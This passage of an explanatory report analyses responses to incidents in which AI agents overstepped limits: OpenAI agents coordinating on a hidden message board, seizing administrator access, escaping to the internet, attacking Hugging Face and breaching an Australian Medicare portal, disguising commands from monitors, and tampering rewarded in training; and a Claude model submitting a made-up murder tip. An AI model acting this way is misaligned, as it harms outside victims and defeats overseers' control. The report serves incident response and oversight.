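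The responders on June 27 had found two of the most important facts, the message board and the route into the network, but not that agents had gained administrator access to the service the evening before. OpenAI does not give the reason for the responders' advice. One likely explanation is that an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to probe things, so probing in the wrong place may have looked like a side effect of the test.

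The response on July 5 was much stronger. Responders saved the storage before rebuilding, which preserved the evidence, and revoked the credentials, which cut off the agents' access. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, even though on-call staff had known about the board for eight days. In late May, another internal team had also seen an agent using a message board, as well as improper internet access.

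### Why restoring the service restored the hazard

OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service in about five and a half hours. They stopped giving new research runs the shared credential, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and limited the requests that agents could make. At 12:56 UTC on July 6, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. The repair worked by the standards of an ordinary outage, in which nothing tries to cause the failure again.

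Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again, and they soon had a new message board. They later exploited a previously unknown weakness. OpenAI had repaired the service, but the agents still shared it, still looked for ways out, and still had tasks that gave them a reason to look. Some of them also ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed.

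The tasks turned out to matter a great deal. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

According to METR, many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task. Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have reduced the danger even before the software weakness was fixed. OpenAI could not have known METR's figures on July 6, but someone could have asked why the agents had sought control of the service.

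Responders can stop an agent as soon as they know it is doing something outside its task, even if they do not know how or why. The main difference from an outage is that before they let it resume, they need to know which routes it used, whether it could find others, what it left behind, and what made it stray. OpenAI also could not return to an earlier state that it knew to be safe, as a team can after a bad release, because agents had been writing unexpected files to the service since at least April 20.

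### From the alert to full containment

On July 19, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of one of the underlying machines, and created a new administrator account. Some agents that day ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the service. Stopping the earlier agents without removing what they had stored would not have prevented this.

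OpenAI then widened the shutdown in stages:

1. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym from running and at first denied the research environment all outbound network access. The team also concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.
2. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and they locked down its weights.
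3. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it.
4. On July 29, it found another version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut that down too.

In an outage, a narrow mitigation is usually better because it affects fewer users. Here the responders did not know how many agents or which models were involved, so a narrow stop was more likely to miss some of the agents. It would have been safer to pause the whole model family on July 20 and then resume the work that proved harmless. Pausing an internal research model inconveniences the company's researchers but not its customers.

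The discovery on July 29 is a reason to verify any report that everything has stopped. A company needs a list of every running copy of a model and a way to check that list. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which staff order an agent to stop and then confirm that it has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. The drills should include teams of agents, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

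### How the three roles held up

On July 5, responders seem to have focused on the service, which agents had taken over and engineers could rebuild. The agents were also part of the problem, and a specialist in model behaviour might have asked what they would do when the service came back. OpenAI now says that such incidents do not fit neatly into its safety or security categories, and that recognising them can take several specialist teams.

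The operations lead cannot keep sole control over changes while agents are still running, because the agents make changes too. On July 19, the agents replaced parts of the evaluation's software with versions they controlled. Until the agents stop, the lead cannot tell which change had which effect or rely on a repair staying in place. Responders should therefore halt the runs before attempting any repair.

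The clearest failure was in internal communication. If the June 27 responders had recorded the message board in a shared incident document, and the July 5 team had opened it, the leaders would have known about the board before evaluations resumed. The communications lead in a control incident also has to search for earlier alerts, since several may belong to one event. The same gap appeared on July 17, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data, three days before it found evidence that its agents were involved.

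### Was the June decision wrong?

The staff on call on June 27 could not foresee an attack two weeks later, so the advice given that day is easier to condemn now. OpenAI concedes only that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The tests the staff left running also had a safety purpose, because OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Responders might never finish a hacking test if they halted it whenever an agent probed something unexpected.

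A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose that pausing a run costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and that a serious incident would cost $10 million. If the pause would prevent the incident, it pays when the chance of one is higher than:

$20,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

That is a low threshold, but alarms can be frequent. If a company has 600 alarms a year and only one is real, pausing for every alarm costs $12 million and prevents $10 million of harm. If responders can dismiss half of the false alarms without pausing, the cost falls to about $6 million and the policy is worthwhile. The company can also make each pause cheaper by saving the state of the run so it can resume later.

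Including harm to outsiders in this calculation favours stopping more often. The company bears the losses from every pause, while much of the harm from a missed incident falls on an outside firm like Hugging Face, so a company that considers only its own losses will stop too rarely.

By these standards, the responders should have paused that run based on what they knew on June 27. They had more than an alarm, because they had confirmed that agents were using a channel nobody had meant to give them.

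A pause might still not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have closed the known routes and restarted within days, as it did in July. The decision to resume on July 7 probably mattered more. It came after responders had found that agents controlled the service, and OpenAI does not say who approved it.

### OpenAI's four planned changes

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. It has four parts.

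OpenAI is defining which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond at each severity level. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The June 27 findings would have met both criteria.

OpenAI is expanding software that checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

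Under the last new rule, somebody needs a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June somebody needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and tools to halt every run of a given type at once.

**Shared ownership.** The plan will name the teams that must join a response, including security and safety staff. This should bring in someone who asks about the agents as well as the servers, provided the commander has authority to settle disagreements between the teams.

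**Decision rights.** The most important of the four changes is that OpenAI will clarify who can pause or end activity, isolate systems, impose containment, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. It has not published their names or job titles. A single responder should be able to stop an agent, since an unnecessary pause is usually easy to reverse. Restarting should need more approval, and guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires several people to authorise restoring an isolated agent.

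OpenAI claims that its current monitoring software would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before the attack.

### The agencies' first seven practices

The first seven practices cover everything up to when agents resume work, and the last three cover reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the main steps under each.

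| Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, limit communication between them, discard machines after one use where possible, and build a fast way to stop agents |
| 2. Staff readiness | Define levels of severity, hold drills, set up a channel for outsiders' reports, work with independent auditors, and start or resume only when leaders accept the risk |
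| 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's limits, and watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network |
| 4. Protection of monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test the monitors by trying to defeat them |
| 5. Evidence | Save model versions, environments and tamper-resistant logs, have people verify key facts, and look for similar behaviour in other agents |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, revoke credentials, rebuild compromised systems and remove hidden ways back in |
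| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from verified copies, patch or report weaknesses, check that every control works, and record the risk that remains |

Much of this is ordinary security practice, but it newly assumes that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. The agencies therefore recommend canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. They also want companies to write down in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios, and to have software enforce those responses. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown rules should also cover a monitor that fails or shows signs of tampering.

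The behavior of agents at OpenAI supports the fourth practice. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors ultimately receive. Both findings can be true if the logs accurately recorded commands that did something other than what they appeared to do. A monitor that takes such commands at face value would still be misled.

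The fifth practice is hard to carry out at this scale. METR had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". The agencies want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check them. A model may share the blind spots of others in its family.

Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* notes that whether to pause similar agents depends on how severe the incident is. Severity is hard to judge early on, and responders on June 27 might have rated their incident as minor. A company could instead pause similar agents by default and release them once it has checked each group.

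#### Would the recovery checks have worked?

For the seventh practice, the agencies suggest replaying the agents' original actions to see whether the new controls catch them. The practice would have helped on July 7 if it had been available, though perhaps not enough. OpenAI had blocked the earlier routes, so the replayed actions would probably have failed and the controls would have appeared to work, but the agents then found another route.

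A better test is to let the same kind of agent attack the new controls. The agencies also recommend this, but only where an agent that strayed from its task could not harm critical systems. OpenAI would have needed a separate copy of the environment with no physical path to the internet. This takes longer than a replay, but the evaluations could wait.

Approval by senior leaders is also a weak safeguard when they lack the relevant facts. On July 7, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board, so their approval would have added little. Whoever asks for approval should state in writing what the agents did, why the team thinks they did it, and which questions remain open. If the team cannot explain why the agents acted as they did, that is a good reason to wait.

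OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for tampering with their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common over one training run. Simply restarting the run may let the model go on learning the behaviour, while penalising only the cases that the monitor catches may teach it to avoid detection. The agencies therefore ask companies to recover from training incidents in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to see, but they do not specify how.

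### Whether people can decide fast enough

Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Comparing OpenAI's timeline with its new targets gives a rough test of this warning. The targets would allow responders up to an hour to pause a run, with 30 minutes for the notice and 30 for the decision.

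On July 19, a one-hour response would have ended at 13:03. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and took over the machine at 15:59, so pausing them at 13:03 would have prevented both, if the pause had taken effect immediately. People could in principle have responded in time, but the response took more than five hours.

On July 11, agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted credentials for other agents to use. A response one hour after the first theft would have been too late to prevent the sharing, but it would have come well before 16:07, when an agent first ran its own command on Hugging Face's machines. Less than 13 hours after that, agents had administrative control across several groups of machines.

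People can therefore command the response, but software has to take the first step in some cases. The company must decide in advance what each may do without asking. A reasonable division would be:

- **Software** stops a run when an agent crosses an unmistakable boundary, such as reaching the internet from a closed environment, or when the monitor stops working.
- **Any on-call responder** can pause a run, or every run of one evaluation, and does not have to justify a false alarm.
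- **The incident commander** can pause a whole family of models, revoke all the credentials its agents may have used, and cut the research network off from the internet.
- **A group** approves the restart. It should include a security engineer, a specialist in the model's behaviour and an executive who accepts the remaining risk.

Automatic stops suit research runs better than agents that customers depend on. If an agent is partway through moving a hospital's records, stopping it at the wrong moment may do more damage than letting it finish a step. AWS advises companies to prepare a safe fallback for any process that relies on an agent they may have to isolate, and to test the whole procedure every quarter.

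Responders need to stop an agent completely as well as quickly. Participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not contain an agent, because it can reach many tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Responders also have to withdraw the agent's permissions, which they can do quickly only if each agent has its own credentials. OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package service, so revoking it would have affected every run that used it.

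### When an emergency exceeds one company

The July agents also used an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account with a firm that OpenAI calls Organization 1. No single incident commander could act on all of these systems. Agents had left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. OpenAI could stop the agents that wrote the instructions, but only Hugging Face could remove the program.

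California's fire services faced a similar problem in 1970, and FIRESCOPE gave them a second system for allocating crews among several fires. AI companies could copy the idea. Each would keep its own commander, and a small joint group would share findings and agree on when to carry out shutdowns, because agents that lose one foothold may move to another that nobody has found. The companies would need to exchange emergency contacts and practise together beforehand.

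So far, public plans concentrate on preparation. MeriTalk reports that NIST will set up a community of companies and researchers to exchange lessons, and that exercises could help NIST decide what guidance to write. This should make cooperation easier, but it gives nobody the power to order several companies to stop their agents. A government could take that power for extreme cases. The power would be useful if a company refused to act or did not understand the danger, but a mistaken order could shut down services that many people rely on. The power should therefore be narrow, and any order should expire soon unless officials can justify renewing it.

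The hardest case would be an agent that copied its own model's weights to computers outside the developer's control. Switching off the original would not stop the copies, and the developer could not recall them, just as it cannot recall weights it has published. Prevention is therefore much better, and the agencies tell companies to pay particular attention to any channel that could allow such copying.

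According to Mitiga's co-founder in TechRadar, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The test machines had internet access, but the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Contracts for such tests should require both sides to check the connection before starting, and should let either side stop the run without asking the other.

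## Telling affected parties, governments and the public when an AI agent has caused harm

An agent that leaves its test environment can harm an organisation that has never dealt with the developer. That organisation may not have noticed anything, unlike the customers a communications lead writes to in an ordinary outage, who already know that something is wrong and can check the status page. The lead has to work out who owns the affected system, reach someone there who can act, and convince them that the message is genuine.

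The first message to the victim should also ask it to preserve its logs. The developer's logs show which commands the agent sent, but the lead needs the victim's logs to find out what those commands did and whether the agent left anything behind.

Even a security agency can be hard to reach. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that a researcher found keys to some of CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository and sent nine emails that nobody answered. CISA learned of the leak from a reporter on May 15. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to publish contact details in a standard file on their websites, keep reports of security flaws separate from customer support, and acknowledge each report, ideally within two or three business days.

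### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

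Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The break-in happened early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. The table uses Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 days at most |
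| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days at least |
| From the email to the agency's staff reading it | September 10 to 11 | 35½ hours |
| From reading it to taking the portal offline | September 11 to 15 | 4 days |

TechRadar reports that 84 days passed between the break-in and the email, but it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days using either country's dates for both events.

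The first two delays have different remedies. OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed past runs after the attack on Hugging Face, so better monitoring in June could have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI knew about the break-in during the next 29 days, and attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Meanwhile, the portal still had the flaw, which anyone else who found it could have used.

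OpenAI also reported the break-in through a slow channel. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it in a daily sweep. They opened it well within the two or three business days that CISA's guidance allows for an acknowledgement, but most tips sent to such inboxes are about weaknesses that somebody might use, which are less urgent than a break-in. A phone call to the agency's round-the-clock security operations centre would probably have saved a day or more.

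Australia caused some of the delay. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute were not told until nine days after the email. The agency is also often slow to report its own breaches. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that it had taken 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator. Those delays are not fully comparable with OpenAI's 29 days, because a late report to a regulator does not usually leave the victim of a break-in unaware that its system is open.

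#### What OpenAI told parliament

On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

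Kwon said nobody had gone directly to ministers because staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI will now notify affected parties even before it fully understands an event. It now monitors training models in real time, and it had recently told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case and the figure comes from OpenAI.

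The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still looking for old cases by reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search the records. With that many cases, the communications lead needs a team and a list that shows who has replied.

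### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The message claimed that the sender had seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Anthropic, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

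Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be writing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page had not described a suspect. Whatever the model intended, the police could have received what looked like a witness's message.

Anthropic found its AI model's false homicide tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it. It told the police on October 7 and met them the next day, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notice to October 8, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. By their dates, detection took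 72 of the 81 days, so a faster notice would have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

The harm was small because the website's email system had marked the tip as spam and no investigator saw it. Anthropic could not have found this out alone. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that the police met with the company and then found the submission in the website's records and the email still in the spam folder. If the department had emptied that folder every month, it would have been harder to show that nobody had acted on the tip.

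Mitiga's co-founder warns in TechRadar that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A 90-day limit would have left the Philadelphia police nine days to save their records after Anthropic's notice, and Services Australia seven after OpenAI's. If either company had spent another two weeks checking facts before giving notice, investigators could have lost their best evidence.

### How long disclosure usually takes

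Manifold Security, an AI security company, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports the figures as of October 30. The incidents occurred between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases and the exact model and version in 12%.

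This count comes from a vendor, Manifold, which benefits if companies worry about agents. Like any list compiled from public reports, it omits incidents that companies keep secret and includes recent ones only if they were disclosed quickly. An incident from early September, for example, had to become public within about two months to make the list. Both gaps probably make the median too low. The figure also combines detection with notification, and a company may have warned the victim privately long before it published anything.

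Mitiga's co-founder says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts between July and October. He counts more than 80 in his own tally of laboratories' reports and documented instances. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

Companies sometimes disclose an incident only when a journalist asks about it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

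### What the US agencies ask for

National Law Review summarises the three reporting practices in the document by NIST, NSA and CISA.

| Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through. Give their responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with suppliers and testing partners. |
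| 9. Notify government | Meet all legal duties first, including reports to CISA and law enforcement. Then voluntarily tell NIST's and the NSA's AI centres about control incidents and near-misses, with an explanation of why the agent acted. |
| 10. Share information publicly | Publish when and where the law requires it, and consider an independent audit. |

The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want public disclosure, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". That wording gives a developer a lot of discretion to delay. The eighth practice is more useful because a victim can search the transcripts to find exactly what the agent did.

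AI companies in the United States may now have to notify parties affected by incidents involving their models. On October 9, Trump administration officials announced that they were requiring companies to do this and to deal with the incidents. Ghaffary reports the announcement in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* but names no law behind it, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

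#### The victims' side

Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the document leaves victims exposed. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of the known victims was doing either when an agent reached it. He wants potential victims to be easy to contact, keep logs for longer than 90 days, and put notification terms in their contracts with AI suppliers. He also points out that a developer can revoke only the credentials it controls. The victim has to cancel any others the agent obtained and look for programs or accounts it left behind.

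His company sells security services to such organisations, but the criticism is fair. The eighth practice calls for a developer to send a warning but doesn't cover what the recipient should do with it. Services Australia took the portal offline four days after reading OpenAI's email. A one-page guide for recipients could shorten this delay, starting with saving the logs and disconnecting the affected system if the recipient can do without it. The Philadelphia police had no dealings with Anthropic, so a contract would not have helped them, and guidance for victims has to cover warnings from strangers.

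### Legal deadlines

Some US state laws and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents to a government. Fischer and Presta conclude that no US federal law clearly requires this.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent reports a suitable authority such as the police | January 1, 2026 |
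| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Essentially the same | 72 hours | DIGIT, the state agency that monitors incidents | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and allows 72 hours.

The rules on which incidents must be reported matter more than the deadlines. California's definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare break-in injured nobody, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definitions. If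 New York's deadline had applied to the break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 15, 26 days before it sent its email.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is disputed. It covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

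Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's Act identifies the developers it regulates by the money and computing power used to train a model. A model trained with less of both can do as much damage if it has the right tools and little supervision. They propose criteria based on autonomy, tools and setting, and they want reporting duties to cover the whole chain from developer to user. They also warn that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, so reporting should be less burdensome for them.

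#### One incident under all of these laws

Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control on March 1, 2027, enters a hospital's network and changes the settings on infusion pumps. A patient is injured, and the hospital blames a faulty pump. The developer discovers what happened at 9 a.m. on April 24, 54 days later, the same delay as in the Medicare case. Some pumps still have the wrong settings. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. If all four laws also apply, their deadlines are as follows.

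| Date | Days since the harm | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | 54 | The EU duty to report without undue delay begins |
| April 25, 9 a.m. | 55 | California's urgent report, because patients are still in danger |
| April 27, 9 a.m. | 57 | Reports to New York and Illinois |
| April 29 | 59 | First report to the AI Office, if the developer has signed the code |
| May 9 | 69 | California's ordinary report |
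| May 30 | 90 | None, but a hospital that keeps logs for 90 days loses its record of the break-in |

Every legal deadline starts at discovery, so even under the strictest one, a report comes only on day 55. None of these reports goes to the hospital, although only the hospital can correct the pumps. Other laws or a contract may require the developer to warn the hospital, but the communications lead should call it within minutes and leave the government forms to a colleague.

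### Early notice and its costs

Kwon's reason for waiting has some merit, because a mistaken notice wastes the recipient's time. Services Australia had analysts working overnight and brought in penetration testers to confirm OpenAI's report. An organisation that received several false warnings might start to ignore them. A sensible threshold for sending a notice is evidence in the developer's logs that an agent did something on an outside system without permission. The developer can investigate the cause, the full extent and the agent's reasons after sending it.

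For the invented hospital, the lead could phone and then send this:

> **On March 1, an AI agent we were running got into your network without permission and changed the settings on at least one infusion pump.** Please check every pump by hand now, and preserve all network and device logs from February 28 onwards. We have stopped the agent. We do not yet know how it got in or whether it left anything behind. You can confirm this message by calling our main switchboard and asking for the incident commander. We will phone you again by 1 p.m.

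Recipients can see from the heading that a break-in has already happened, so staff are less likely to file the message with ordinary tips. If the developer later learns that the agent changed 12 pumps, it will have nothing to retract.

Lawyers may still hesitate to disclose an incident. Australia's government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI's agent had broken the law, and a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself. National Law Review suggests that, where appropriate, companies conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction so that some findings stay confidential. A company can follow this advice and still send a short factual warning on the first day, because the warning contains no analysis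 of fault. Delay also creates legal and political trouble. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took "way too long" and used an unacceptable channel.

The risk that criminals will exploit an open vulnerability is a good reason to delay publishing it, but not to delay a private warning. If OpenAI had announced the flaw on August 12, criminals could have used it before Services Australia closed the portal. A phone call to Services Australia that day would have carried hardly any such risk. Ivanti's security chief, Jack Nelson, told IT Brew that putting customers' safety first often means contacting a product's users before the public.

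An affected party may want to keep the matter quiet for longer than its safety requires. On September 18, Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so secrecy did much less to protect it. Anthropic left most organisations unnamed in its October report, partly because some had asked it to. Withholding the names protects the organisations without hiding what the models did.

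A developer should give the affected party a say over names, technical details and timing, but not an unlimited veto. The two sides could agree in the first week on a publication date and postpone it only if a repair is unfinished. Other organisations may have the same flaw or have encountered the same agent, and they cannot check their logs until somebody tells them what to look for.
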